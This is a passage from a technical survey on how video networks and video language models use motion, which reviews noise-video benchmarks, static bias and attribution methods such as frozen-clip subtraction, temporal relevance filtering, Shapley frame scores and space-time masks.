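The same idea has become a test for video language models, which take a video and a written question and answer in words. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 noise videos hiding words, objects and moving scenes. For a word or object, they start with a mask of its shape and two patterns of black and white noise. The pattern inside the mask slides one way and the pattern outside slides the other way. With v as the speed and t as the frame number, the pixel at column x and row y is

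$$F_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}N_{\text{in}}(x,\;y+vt) & \text{inside the mask}\\ N_{\text{out}}(x,\;y-vt) & \text{outside the mask}\end{cases}$$

where the patterns wrap around at the edge of the frame. If the noise specks are one pixel in size, each frame is a set of independent random values whatever the word is, so no single frame can reveal it.

Two frames can reveal the word. A pixel inside a letter has the value that was v rows below it in the previous frame, and a pixel outside has the value that was v rows above. One pixel is not enough to tell whether it lies inside a letter, because if half the specks are white, the wrong row matches half the time by chance. Ten pixels would all match the wrong row only about once in 1,000 tries. The word can therefore be found only by comparing patches of pixels across frames, and a separate score for each voxel cannot express that kind of relation.

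Six people identified 98% of the hidden content. Every video language model tested scored 0%, including in the paper's April 2026 revision. Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup". Scores did not improve when an AI judge accepted paraphrases or when the models were told to look for motion. Two models still scored 0% after fine-tuning on up to 1,100 noise videos.

Upadhyay and colleagues used a conventional flow algorithm to find the boundaries between regions moving differently, then drew them on the noise frames, turning the motion into a picture. This raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score to 51.5% and GPT-4o's to 59.1%. Nearly all of the gain was on words and objects. Neither model reached 4% on the moving scenes, where limbs and other parts move in different directions and break up the boundaries.

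Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' architecture, but the evidence is mixed. V-JEPA 2, a video network that processes frames jointly, stayed near 50% even when they trained it only to tell clips with hidden content from plain noise, which supports their explanation. However, the X3D M result from 2022 shows that an ordinary 3D convolutional network can learn from moving noise, given a larger training set and a different task. Too little training of the right kind could therefore explain at least some of the zeros.

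The newest models scored in the April 2026 revision are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, so SpookyBench's zeros come from an earlier generation. The best evidence on later models comes from a similar test in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In its 600 three-second clips, drifting background dots hide words, rotating objects and human actions, and each clip has six possible answers. People scored 99.6%. Of ten models that received sampled frames, the best was Gemini 3 Flash at 20.9%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 19.2% and GPT-5.4 19.0%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the background dots, nine of the ten models read every word, so the questions and answer format were not the obstacle.

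The test was not quite fair to the models, because the clips run at 30 frames per second and the models received only 10. Upadhyay and colleagues had shown some of their own clips to three people at reduced frame rates. Accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 12.8% at 5. At 10 frames per second, people could read only 36% of the words. Zhang and colleagues used different stimuli, so we can't subtract this drop in accuracy from the gap they found, but missing frames probably account for part of that gap. Missing frames cannot fully explain the results on SpookyBench, where four models scored 0% at every frame rate up to 30.

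NDTV's *This 'Ghost Font' Can Only Be Read by Humans* (2026) describes an informal test of slightly newer models. Developer Eric Lu wrote messages in moving dots and showed them to Fable and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026. He said the models struggled to read them until he explained the technique. Because this was one person's demonstration and included decoy text to mislead the models, it doesn't show how well the newest models would do on SpookyBench itself.

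### Static bias in ordinary videos

Noise videos test whether a model can use motion at all. In an ordinary video, motion and appearance usually indicate the same answer, so a model can rely on either. *Static bias* is the tendency to rely on appearance even when movement defines the task. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) also uses a narrower term, *background bias*, for cases where the scene behind the action strongly influences the answer.

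The training data encourage this reliance on appearance, because a network can classify most UCF-101 videos correctly without learning anything about movement. In the 2022 experiments on that dataset, ResNet50 reached 65.6% accuracy from a single frame, while I3D reached 67.8% from eight frames and R2+1D, another 3D convolutional network, reached 68.2% from sixteen. Seeing the video therefore added about two or three points for those two networks. Better networks gained more, with X3D M 16 points ahead of ResNet50.

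The bias is difficult to measure with ordinary frames because they always carry some appearance evidence. Ilic and colleagues make this criticism of two earlier approaches. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) identified the action classes that depend most on temporal information. Another group changed the visual style of videos to compare how far networks and datasets lean towards static or dynamic information. Single frames still contained clues to the action in both cases, so neither could fully isolate the use of motion.

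Another way to test for the bias is to damage one kind of evidence and check whether a model detects the damage. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) did this with spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects and colour shifts, and temporal ones, such as shuffled frames and reversed actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 91.3% of the spatial anomalies and 30.6% of the temporal ones. Model size made little difference to temporal accuracy, which was 2.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 2.8% for the 72-billion one, while spatial accuracy rose from 19.3% to 56.2%. Models often described shuffled or reversed footage as if it were a normal sequence of events.

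A model can score low on a motion task even if it has extracted the motion. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) uses videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down, with random start and end points so that position reveals less about direction. Video language models could name the object's colour but often got its direction wrong, even though the direction was recoverable from their internal activity. So "static bias" can mean either that a model never extracts the motion or that it extracts the motion but doesn't use it in the answer.

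### Heat on a moving limb

Static bias makes the display problem much more serious. Heat on a moving arm is consistent with both a shape detector and a motion detector, so viewers interpret it using what they already believe about such networks. Guessing motion would usually be right if video networks nearly always relied on it, but a network like MViTv2 can classify every ordinary clip correctly and then perform close to chance when only motion is left. For such a network, appearance is the safer guess, even when the heat follows a swinging arm perfectly.

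*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) shows how easily the inference goes wrong. The paper asks whether video models use motion only when researchers suppress appearance, for example by reducing players to silhouettes. It trains a network on full-appearance basketball clips of 109 players to tell three-pointers from free throws. The saliency maps, or attribution maps, follow the raised arm, the release of the ball and the lift of the torso. The paper treats this as a sign that the network attends to how the shot is made, whereas the same family of models shifts towards static appearance when the task is to identify the player.

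The contrast between the two tasks suggests that static bias depends on what a network has to predict as well as on its design. But a raised arm and a lifted torso are also poses, and a single frame can show both. In the paper's player identity results, one frame was enough to support recognition, and using all the frames as static poses closed much of the gap to the video models. A network that recognises the pose would also be expected to produce heat on the shooting arm.

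Attribution maps for appearance-free clips would avoid this ambiguity, because no frame contains a pose to recognise. If a network classified a noise video correctly and its map highlighted the hidden arm, the arm's static appearance could not be the reason. The studies that introduced the Appearance Free Dataset, its dotted successor and SpookyBench include no such maps. Upadhyay and colleagues print coloured overlays on noise frames, but they compute them from optical flow, so the overlays show where the motion is rather than which parts of the frame a model used.

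Even in a map of this kind, heat on the hidden arm could reflect either the arm's path or the outline that its motion reveals over time. Kumar and Giese added flickering dots because of this ambiguity. The map would also describe only the network's behaviour on noise. Given the original video, where the arm is visible in every frame, the same network could go back to recognising the arm's shape.

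## Extracting motion from existing maps

The first attempts to separate motion from appearance did arithmetic on the finished maps and left the network and the attribution method unchanged. Hiley and colleagues published two such methods, both for C3D on UCF-101. The 2019 method subtracts the map of a frozen clip from the map of the real clip. The 2020 method keeps only the relevance that changes sharply over time.

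### Subtracting the map of a frozen clip

A frozen clip contains no movement, so any relevance in its map should come from appearance. Hiley and colleagues reasoned that taking this relevance away from the original map would leave the part due to motion. For a 16-frame clip, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the deep Taylor map of the original clip.
2. For each frame, make a clip that repeats the frame 16 times, and compute its map.
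3. Subtract each frame's frozen scores from its original scores.

Write $R_{p,t}(x)$ for the relevance of pixel p in frame t of clip x, and $x^{(t)}$ for the clip that repeats frame t. The motion score is then

$$M_{p,t} = R_{p,t}(x) - R_{p,t}\big(x^{(t)}\big)$$

Deep Taylor decomposition has a separate rule for each type of layer. Anders and colleagues list the ones for C3D. In a hidden layer, neuron i receives from neuron j the share

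$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^{+}}$$

where $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Pooling layers divide relevance in proportion to the activations they pool, and the first layer has a rule that takes account of the lowest and highest possible pixel values. No rule turns a positive score into a negative one, so a map that starts from a positive output has no negative values.

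Hiley and colleagues illustrated the method with the pull-up clip and the tennis serve. The lawn and the building behind the tennis player look the same when the clip is frozen, so subtraction should cancel much of their relevance and make the player and the ball stand out more.

Subtraction gives the right answer for the two-dot clip, in which Model A scores the presence of a dot and Model B scores a step to the right. Integrated gradients gives each dot in the original clip 0.5 under both models. If we repeat frame 1, the dot is at pixel 2 in both frames. Model A still outputs 1 and each dot still gets 0.5, so the difference for the dot in frame 1 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Model B outputs 0. The dot in frame 1 gets 0 because the pixel that would multiply it is black, so its gradient is 0 all along the path from black. The difference under Model B is therefore 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

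The same calculation for frame 2 gives the same results, so subtraction leaves 0 for Model A and 0.5 per dot for Model B. It also leaves 0 for Model C, which requires a dot in both frames, whether or not the dot has moved. The method can distinguish the models because it runs each one again on a new input, which provides information that the original map lacks.

However, freezing removes all differences between frames, including some that are not motion. For example, a model might output 1 if a dot appears at pixel 2 in one frame and pixel 3 in another, in either order. Neither frozen clip contains both positions, so this model also gets 0.5 per dot after subtraction. Yet its output stays the same when the clip runs backwards, while Model B's falls to 0. A real network that recognised an open hand in one frame and a closed fist in another could be mistaken for a motion detector in the same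 way.

### Where subtraction goes wrong

Subtracting one non-negative map from another can give negative values, which have no clear meaning here. Suppose a dot stays at pixel 2 but dims from a brightness of 1 to 0.5, and a model adds the two brightnesses and caps the total at 1. The model outputs 1 for the real clip and for both frozen clips, so there is no effect of movement to explain. But integrated gradients gives the bright dot 2/3 and the dim dot 1/3 in the real clip, while each scores 1/2 in its own frozen clip. Subtracting the frozen scores from the real ones leaves +1/6 on the bright dot and −1/6 on the dim one. The −1/6 reflects the dim dot's larger share of the output when the bright one is gone, not evidence against the output.

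Hiley and colleagues acknowledged that their two parts did not sum to the original relevance. With a signed difference, the parts sum to the original by definition, but they may not when a heatmap shows only the positive values. In the dimming example, the appearance scores total 1 and the positive motion score is 1/6, so the parts sum to 7/6, although the model's output is only 1. In 2020, they took the negative values in their earlier maps as a sign that subtraction could not split relevance accurately. They concluded that it could only highlight regions where temporal relevance was possibly high.

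A more serious fault is that frozen clips are unlike anything in the training data. C3D classed frozen frames of the pull-up clip as a golf swing or a clean and jerk, yet the method uses C3D's maps of those frames to measure appearance evidence. Deep Taylor scores sum to the class score, so if unfamiliarity alone halves the pull-up score, relevance can fall throughout the map. A wall with 4 units of relevance in the real clip might have 2 in the frozen one. Subtracting the maps would then give the wall 2 units of motion relevance, even though it never moved.

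Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, measured this problem in C3D by replacing each UCF-101 clip with a single repeated frame, which lowered accuracy from 79% to 54%. They then trained a generator network to expand one frame into 16 that would produce activity in C3D similar to a real clip's. The generator received no class labels and, during the test, no information about the clip's real movement. It recovered about 16 of the 25 lost points. When they also chose the frame on which C3D was most confident, the gap fell to 6 points.

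Most of the drop therefore did not come from losing the clip's own motion. The 6 points measure what the real movement added beyond what the generator could infer from a still frame, so C3D's total use of motion could be larger. For example, the generator added plausible movement around a juggler, and a network that relied on typical juggling movements could have used it.

Repeating frames may still be better than the alternatives. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha (2026) compared ways to fill the gaps left by removed frames and reported better results from repeating a neighbouring frame than from using black frames or samples from other videos. However, those clips usually kept several different frames, so they were less unusual than a clip made from a single repeated frame.

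Freezing can also strengthen the border effect, the extra relevance on a clip's first and last frames. The method subtracts scores at the same frame position, so some of this effect should cancel. But if the effect is stronger in the frozen clip than in the real one, subtraction will remove too much at the ends and leave negative values there.

The last objection from 2020 was computation time, which grows with the number of frames. A 16-frame clip needs 17 maps instead of one. By the 2020 paper's timings, one map took 1.16 milliseconds with deep Taylor decomposition and 136 milliseconds with Grad-CAM, so 17 would take about 20 milliseconds and 2.3 seconds. Sixteen frames last about half a second at 30 frames per second, so subtraction would have been fast enough for live video with deep Taylor decomposition but not with Grad-CAM.

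### Filtering relevance along time

Selective relevance, the 2020 method, needs only the original map. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video models by removing parts of the input, describes selective relevance as a response to the weaknesses of subtraction.

The method uses a Sobel filter, a small grid of weights that image software uses to find edges. Along a row of pixels, the filter compares values on either side of a point and responds strongly where brightness changes. Hiley and colleagues apply it along the time axis of the relevance map, where it finds sudden changes in a pixel's score. With $h'_t$ for the filter and $*$ for sliding it over the map R, the result is

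$$G_t(R) = h'_t * R$$

They then keep the original relevance wherever $G_t$ exceeds a user-chosen threshold and set it to zero elsewhere. The experiments used a threshold of four standard deviations. As written, the rule keeps changes in only one direction. Using the size of the change instead would keep both rises and falls in relevance.

Hiley and colleagues filter the map rather than the video because an irrelevant region should keep a nearly constant score however much it moves. Filtering the video would pick out every sharp movement, including those the network ignores. In a jet-ski clip, for example, the filtered deep Taylor map kept the jet ski and dropped the surf and buoys, although all were moving. In a javelin clip, it kept the runner's legs and the track. These examples came from the four clips that scored best on overlap with optical flow, so they show the method at its best.

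The filter is also fast, adding about 0.55 milliseconds to deep Taylor decomposition and about 1 millisecond to Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant. Hiley and colleagues ran the filter on live webcam video and found it useful for debugging.

### Relevance that moves

The filter fails on the two-dot clip. Under Model A, the score at pixel 2 falls from 0.5 in frame 1 to 0 in frame 2, and the score at pixel 3 rises from 0 to 0.5. Model B produces an identical map. Because the filter receives only the map, no threshold can separate the two models.

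| Model | Motion score of each dot after subtraction | Change in relevance at pixels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a dot in either frame | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| B: a step to the right | 0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| C: a dot in both frames | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |

The filter finds relevance that moves, even when that relevance is not due to motion. If a network recognises a runner's legs by their shape, the relevance at any fixed pixel still rises and falls as the legs pass. The argument about irrelevant regions is correct for a passer-by whom the network ignores, since that person will not appear in the filtered map, but it does not cover a moving object that is relevant for its appearance.

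Relevance can also change when nothing moves, as the border effect in frozen clips shows. Even on ordinary clips, the curve that Anders and colleagues fitted to the average map drops by about 15% between the first and second frames. If such a change passes the threshold, the filter cannot distinguish it from a change caused by movement.

Newer architectures have similar effects. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) examined VideoMamba, which reads the patches of a video as a sequence. One of its two passes runs backwards, so the first frame comes last, just before the position that the classifier reads. Across 300 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, Layer-CAM gave the first frame the highest relevance in 86.7% of them, and an adapted form of relevance propagation did so in 67.0%. If each of the 16 frames were equally likely to rank highest, the figure would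 be about 6%. With their own attribution method, designed for this architecture, the first frame ranked highest in 28.0% of clips. A time filter on the Layer-CAM or relevance propagation maps would often find a change at the start of the clip because of the order in which the network reads the frames.

The filter can also remove motion evidence, because that evidence can keep a constant score. Each cell of C3D's Grad-CAM map covered eight frames and 1/49 of the picture. If a punchbag swings within one of those cells throughout the clip, Grad-CAM may give the cell the same score at both time positions. The filter would then remove that cell, even if the model's decision depended entirely on the swing. On real clips, Hiley and colleagues saw that the centre of a Grad-CAM hot region stayed stable while its edges fluctuated. The filtered map therefore favoured the edges, and in many cases most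 frames had no relevance left.

### The optical flow test

Hiley and colleagues tested the filter on 1,010 UCF-101 videos, divided into 12,219 clips. No one knew which relevance was truly due to motion, so they used optical flow as a reference. Their score, which they call precision, is the share of relevant voxels that also have flow:

$$P = \frac{\text{number of voxels with } R > 0 \text{ and } O > 0}{\text{number of voxels with } R > 0}$$

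where R is the relevance and O is the optical flow. They also measured how much of each map survived the filter.

The comparison included guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the signal passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. The average results, in percent, were:

| Map | Overlap with flow, unfiltered | Overlap with flow, filtered | Relevant voxels kept | Relevance kept |
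|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.8 | 41.1 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2 | 36.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 36.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.5 | – | – | – |

Filtering raised the overlap for all three maps, most for deep Taylor decomposition. The filtered maps concentrated more on moving regions, which makes them easier to read when the background is cluttered. But even after filtering, more than half of the relevant voxels had no flow, and the unfiltered guided backpropagation map scored higher than any filtered map.

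The test cannot detect the error in the two-dot example, because optical flow depends only on the video. Both models put all their relevance on the moving dot. If we count the dot as moving in both frames, each map scores 100%, although Model A ignores movement. The optical flow field, used as an attribution map, would also score 100% without running a network. Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, makes the same objection to tests that reward heat on moving body parts, since a map that highlights the arm for any reason will score well.

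The scores are also hard to interpret because Hiley and colleagues did not report the share of all voxels that have flow, which is the score a random map would get. If that share were 28%, the unfiltered deep Taylor and Grad-CAM maps would be no better than chance. Wang, by contrast, reports that moving body parts make up an average of 13% of the points in each clip, so readers can work out how well random scores would do.

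Camera movement is another problem because it creates flow all over the frame. For this reason, Hiley and colleagues did not calculate recall, the share of moving voxels that the map highlights. Camera movement also affects precision, because relevance on a wall counts as a success when the camera pans across the wall.

Guided backpropagation's high score may not reflect what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, working from the output back to the input. Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should when a network loses its training. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. People and vehicles have strong edges and also tend to be what moves, so an edge map could overlap well with flow whatever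 the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much those tests reveal about the attribution methods, because the task can affect how far a map changes. On tasks designed to control for this, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Hiley and colleagues had a separate reason to distrust guided backpropagation on C3D, where its relevant areas overlapped with those of deep Taylor decomposition by only 2.8% and with those of Grad-CAM by 0.95%. The areas from deep Taylor decomposition and Grad-CAM overlapped with each other by 36.6%.

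Deep Taylor decomposition has a similar weakness, which affects subtraction as well as filtering. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that its maps largely ignore a network's later layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the relevance by a grid of non-negative numbers. Multiplying many such grids pushes every starting signal towards the same pattern, so the last layers can change the map's strength but hardly its shape. On the image network VGG-16, a relevance propagation variant with the same hidden-layer rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a picture of both animals.

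Sixt and colleagues did not test C3D, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Such maps can still be useful despite the effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why they can reliably indicate regions that affect the model's output when covered, even though they barely react to randomised weights. But if C3D's later layers determine how it uses movement, a deep Taylor map may contain little evidence of that use for either method to extract.

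### From lost relevance to static bias

The filter removed about 90% of the relevance from deep Taylor maps and 97% from Grad-CAM maps. Hiley and colleagues concluded that C3D relied heavily on appearance and said they had measured the size of this static bias.

The share that survives depends strongly on the threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/16 of any set of values can lie four or more standard deviations from the average. If the standard deviation comes from the filtered values of the whole clip, at least 93.75% of the clip's voxels must therefore fail a four-standard-deviation test, whether or not the network uses motion. The percentages in the table can exceed 6.25% because they count only relevant voxels, and a few voxels may hold a large share of the relevance. Still, one would expect a low figure from so strict a filter on a map that covers most of the scene.

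The two-dot clip is an extreme case. Between its frames, the five pixel scores change by 0, −0.5, +0.5, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is about 0.32, so the threshold is about 1.26 and no change passes, even for Model B, whose output depends entirely on movement. Adding black pixels to widen each frame to 100 pixels leaves the dots' scores the same but lowers the threshold to about 0.28. Both nonzero changes then pass if the filter treats rises and falls alike, even though the model works exactly as before.

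Hiley and colleagues described the best threshold as subjective and dependent on the data, and suggested lowering it to get better maps. That is reasonable for displaying maps but a problem for measuring bias, because a lower threshold would also make the same network appear less biased.

Hiley and colleagues also argued that deep Taylor decomposition and Grad-CAM were more credible because both showed the bias. But they noted that if C3D were not biased towards appearance, the guided methods would explain motion better. The maps alone therefore cannot show whether C3D is biased, because that determines which maps to trust. Running the filter on a network known to use motion would have been a useful check. Hiley and colleagues proposed a related test on D3D, a network trained to imitate features based on optical flow. A network trained only on moving noise would provide an even clearer test.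 If the filter still removed 90% of that network's relevance, the figure for C3D would be weak evidence of bias.

The conclusion about C3D may still be right. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, the 2014 paper that introduced C3D, describes the network as starting with appearance in the first few frames and then following salient motion. Huang and colleagues found less sign of motion. When they generated a video to match C3D's activity at its last pooling layer, the scene was still recognisable but the visible movement was gone. For about 40% of UCF-101 classes, accuracy on their single-frame clips was within 1 percentage point of accuracy on real clips. Accuracy depended least on real motion for "walking with dog" and most for "push-ups". The accuracy results come from changing the input, so they support static bias more directly than the filtered maps do,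 although the movement added by the generator leaves some doubt.

Some methods still treat evidence on moving pixels as evidence of motion. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) aims to find which training clips taught a video generator to produce its movements. It measures motion in each clip and gives more weight to gradients where pixels move. This usefully reduces the influence of static backgrounds. But a horse's coat moves with the horse, so a clip could still rank highly for teaching the generator what a horse looks like.

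Later methods for explaining classifiers again used freezing. For example, Vasu and colleagues used nearest-frame replacement, and Wang froze single body parts. These methods compare the model's outputs instead of subtracting one map from another.

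## Frame scores and single space-time masks

Another group of methods looks for the frames or regions that matter most to a model's answer, usually without explaining why. The early methods alter part of a clip, run the model again and record how much the class score changes. A newer one, READ, scores every patch from a single run.

### Freezing or reversing a stretch of frames

In 2020, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, in *Interpreting Video Features*, adapted Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game to time. Their mask has one number per frame, from 0 (leave the frame alone) to 1 (replace it with the frame before). With $x_t$ for the original frame, $\tilde x_t$ for the altered one and $m_t$ for the mask, the rule is

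$$\tilde x_t = (1-m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,\tilde x_{t-1}$$

A run of ones repeats the last untouched frame, so that stretch of the clip stands still. The search then looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + F_c(\tilde x)$$

The first term penalises long masks, the second penalises masks that switch on and off, and the third is the score of class c on the altered clip. After 300 steps, the mask should mark a short stretch of the clip that sharply lowers the score when frozen.

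They also tried reversing the order of the marked frames, which keeps every frame in the video. With a mask on frames 4 to 8, the network receives frames 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on.

The experiments compared I3D, a 3D convolutional network, with a convolutional LSTM, which processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier frames. One dataset was Something-Something V2, whose 174 classes describe actions on arbitrary objects, such as "moving something up", so recognising the object helps little. The other was KTH, in which 25 people perform six actions such as clapping and running.

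Reversing whole clips hurt performance much more on Something-Something than on KTH. On Something-Something, I3D's F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms) fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and the LSTM's fell from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, both models' scores fell by only 0.06.

On Something-Something, the masks covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues concluded that I3D responds to shorter events. A simpler explanation they also offer is that the LSTM passes its memory from every frame to the classifier, so a short freeze removes less of the information the classifier receives. The mask search also usually came closer to its objective with I3D, which makes the mask lengths hard to compare.

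Single clips are more informative, because they show the effects of freezing and reversal side by side. These are some of I3D's scores:

| Clip | Original | Stretch frozen | Stretch reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two things apart | 0.994 | 0.083 | 0.856 |
| Two things passing each other | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.414 |
| Turning the camera downwards | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Clapping | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
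| Running | 0.993 | 0.208 | 0.999 |

The search chose these stretches because freezing them lowered the score, so the comparison with reversal is biased towards freezing. Reversal still made the score fall sharply on the camera clip, where playing part of a downward turn backwards makes it an upward turn. For the clip of two things moving apart, a score of 0.856 after reversal does not prove that I3D ignored direction, because the frames outside the mask kept their order and could still show the objects close together at the start and far apart at the end.

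### Sharing the score among frames

A mask picks out a stretch but does not say how much each frame contributed. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, used Shapley values for this, with frames as the players. The score of frame i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{X' \subseteq X\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|X'|!\,(|X|-|X'|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\big[f(X'\cup\{i\}) - f(X')\big]$$

where X is the full set of frames, X′ is any selection that leaves out frame i, and f is the class score. The fraction gives every order of joining the same weight. A positive score means that the frame supports the class on average, and a negative one means that it distracts from it.

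Most video models need a fixed number of frames, so when frames are removed, something normally has to fill the gaps. To avoid feeding the model unnatural clips, Price and Damen trained a separate small network for each number of frames from one to eight and averaged the outputs. The resulting model accepts a clip of any length. The small networks work on features that an image network has already extracted, so rerunning them takes little compute.

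Exact Shapley values still take a lot of computation. A 49-frame video would need about 10¹⁴ evaluations, but sampling reduced this to 49,000. On 16-frame clips, sampling fewer than 19% of the possible frame selections gave scores that had a 0.99 correlation with the exact ones.

The main test removed frames from eight-frame Something-Something clips. When the four lowest-scored frames were dropped, the accuracy of TRN, a network that learns relations between frames, rose by 20%. The gain was 8% with Grad-CAM scores and 7% with integrated gradients. As Price and Damen point out, these gains overstate how well all three methods work, because the frames were scored for the correct class and choosing which to remove therefore relied on knowing the right answer. The comparison between methods is still useful because all three had the same advantage.

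They also computed frame attribution scores for TSN, a network that only adds up its scores for separate frames. TSN therefore cannot detect movement from one position to another. Its attribution scores still have peaks and troughs, so the peaks must come from what the individual frames show.

The choice of attribution method mattered less for TSN than for TRN. The Shapley scores correlated with integrated gradients at 0.85 on TSN but only 0.60 on TRN. One would expect this if much of the disagreement comes from how each method divides the joint effects of several frames.

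Wijayasingha objects that Price and Damen's scores explain the newly trained model instead of the original one. *MoCKEFA* keeps the original network and fills gaps by freezing. It first looks for frames that can stand in for their neighbours:

1. Start a group with two neighbouring frames, and find which of them can replace both with the least damage to the model's confidence.
2. Add the next frame to the group, and choose again between it and the current stand-in.
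3. When the damage passes a threshold, close the group and start the next one.

The Shapley calculation then divides the score among the stand-ins, or keyframes. On UCF-101, a 3D network called R3D gave the same answer on 98% of clips when an average of 3.7 still frames replaced the original 16. On Something-Something, a V-JEPA model needed 5.9 keyframes to keep its answer on 89% of clips.

R3D could usually reach its answer from a slide show of about four frames, without the smooth movement between them. However, a slide show still contains large changes of position, and the search picks the frames that best preserve the model's confidence, so the result does not rule out that R3D uses motion.

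In the removal test on Something-Something, removing the highest-scored keyframes first gave an average class probability of 0.34 (lower is better), compared with 0.46 for random removal. Scoring single frames and averaging the scores within each group gave 0.38 with Shapley values and 0.48 with Grad-CAM, so the Grad-CAM result was slightly worse than random.

### One mask over the whole clip

Frame scores show when something matters but not where. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces spatio-temporal extremal perturbation (STEP), which searches for both at once.

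Extremal perturbation is an earlier method for still images. It deals with a nuisance in mask searches like Fong and Vedaldi's, where one setting has to balance the size of the mask against the class score. Extremal perturbation fixes the size first and then looks for the best mask of that size. For a clip X with T frames of H by W pixels, and a share v of the voxels to keep, the search is

$$M_v = \arg\max_{M:\ \sum M = vTHW} \Phi_c(M \otimes X)$$

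Here $\Phi_c$ is the probability of class c, and $M \otimes X$ is the clip with the kept voxels sharp and the others blurred. To hold the mask's area steady, the method sorts the mask values from high to low and penalises any difference from a list of vTHW ones followed by zeros. This constraint applies to the clip as a whole, so the mask can concentrate most of its area in a few frames.

With only the area term to constrain them, the masks flickered from frame to frame, picked up unrelated objects and tended to concentrate on frames near the ends of the clip. Li and colleagues therefore added a smoothness term. They slide an ellipsoid, 11 by 11 positions wide and 7 frames long, over the mask, average the values inside it, and apply the same sorting penalty to these averages. This favours solid blobs that last for several frames. Penalising differences between neighbouring frames would have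 been simpler, but it would also have penalised masks that follow a moving object.

They tested STEP on R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, and on VGG16LSTM, which extracts features from each frame and passes them to a recurrent network. The spatial test counts how often the highest point of the map lands on or near a hand-drawn box around the person acting. The temporal test joins a kitchen action to footage of its background and counts how often the highest-scored frame belongs to the action. The results, in percent, were:

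| Method | Spatial, R(2+1)D | Spatial, VGG16LSTM | Temporal, R(2+1)D | Temporal, VGG16LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Excitation backprop for recurrent networks | – | 46.5 | – | 57.0 |
| Area term only | 47.6 | 47.2 | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 49.0 |

The smoothness term clearly helped, especially along the time dimension. But on the recurrent network, an older method designed for such networks found the action more often than STEP did. STEP did best on a harder spatial test with small kitchen objects, though it hit the right object only about 9% of the time.

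None of these tests checks whether the model used movement. Suppose the mask may keep two of the ten voxels in the two-dot clip. The best mask keeps both dots, whether the model scores the presence of a dot (Model A), a step to the right (Model B) or a dot in both frames (Model C). All three models therefore get the same mask, which marks the correct positions in the correct frames.

### A box that follows the object

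The oldest way to find important regions is to slide a blank box over an image and see where it lowers the class score. In a video, a box that stays in one place soon loses a moving object. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, made the box follow the object:

1. Place a grid of anchor points on the first frame, 8 pixels apart, and centre a 16 by 16 pixel box on each.
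2. Move each point along the optical flow from frame to frame, taking its box with it, until the clip ends or the point leaves the picture.
3. Compare the paths of the points, and combine each box with the boxes that move most like it, so that one mask can hide a whole person.
4. Run the network once for each combined mask, and give every voxel the average score over all the masks, counting zero whenever a mask hid it.

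A voxel therefore scores high if the class score stays high while the voxel is visible and drops only when something covers it. The method is called adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis because the box's path changes.

Uchiyama and colleagues ran it on 3,783 UCF-101 test videos. For R3D, the results were:

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Highest point on the person | Seconds per map |
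|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.203 | 0.656 | 68.8% | 0.02 |
| Fixed box | 0.149 | 0.631 | 65.9% | 4.76 |
| STEP | 0.145 | 0.555 | 70.5% | 18.71 |
| Box following the flow | 0.155 | 0.671 | 73.3% | 0.73 |

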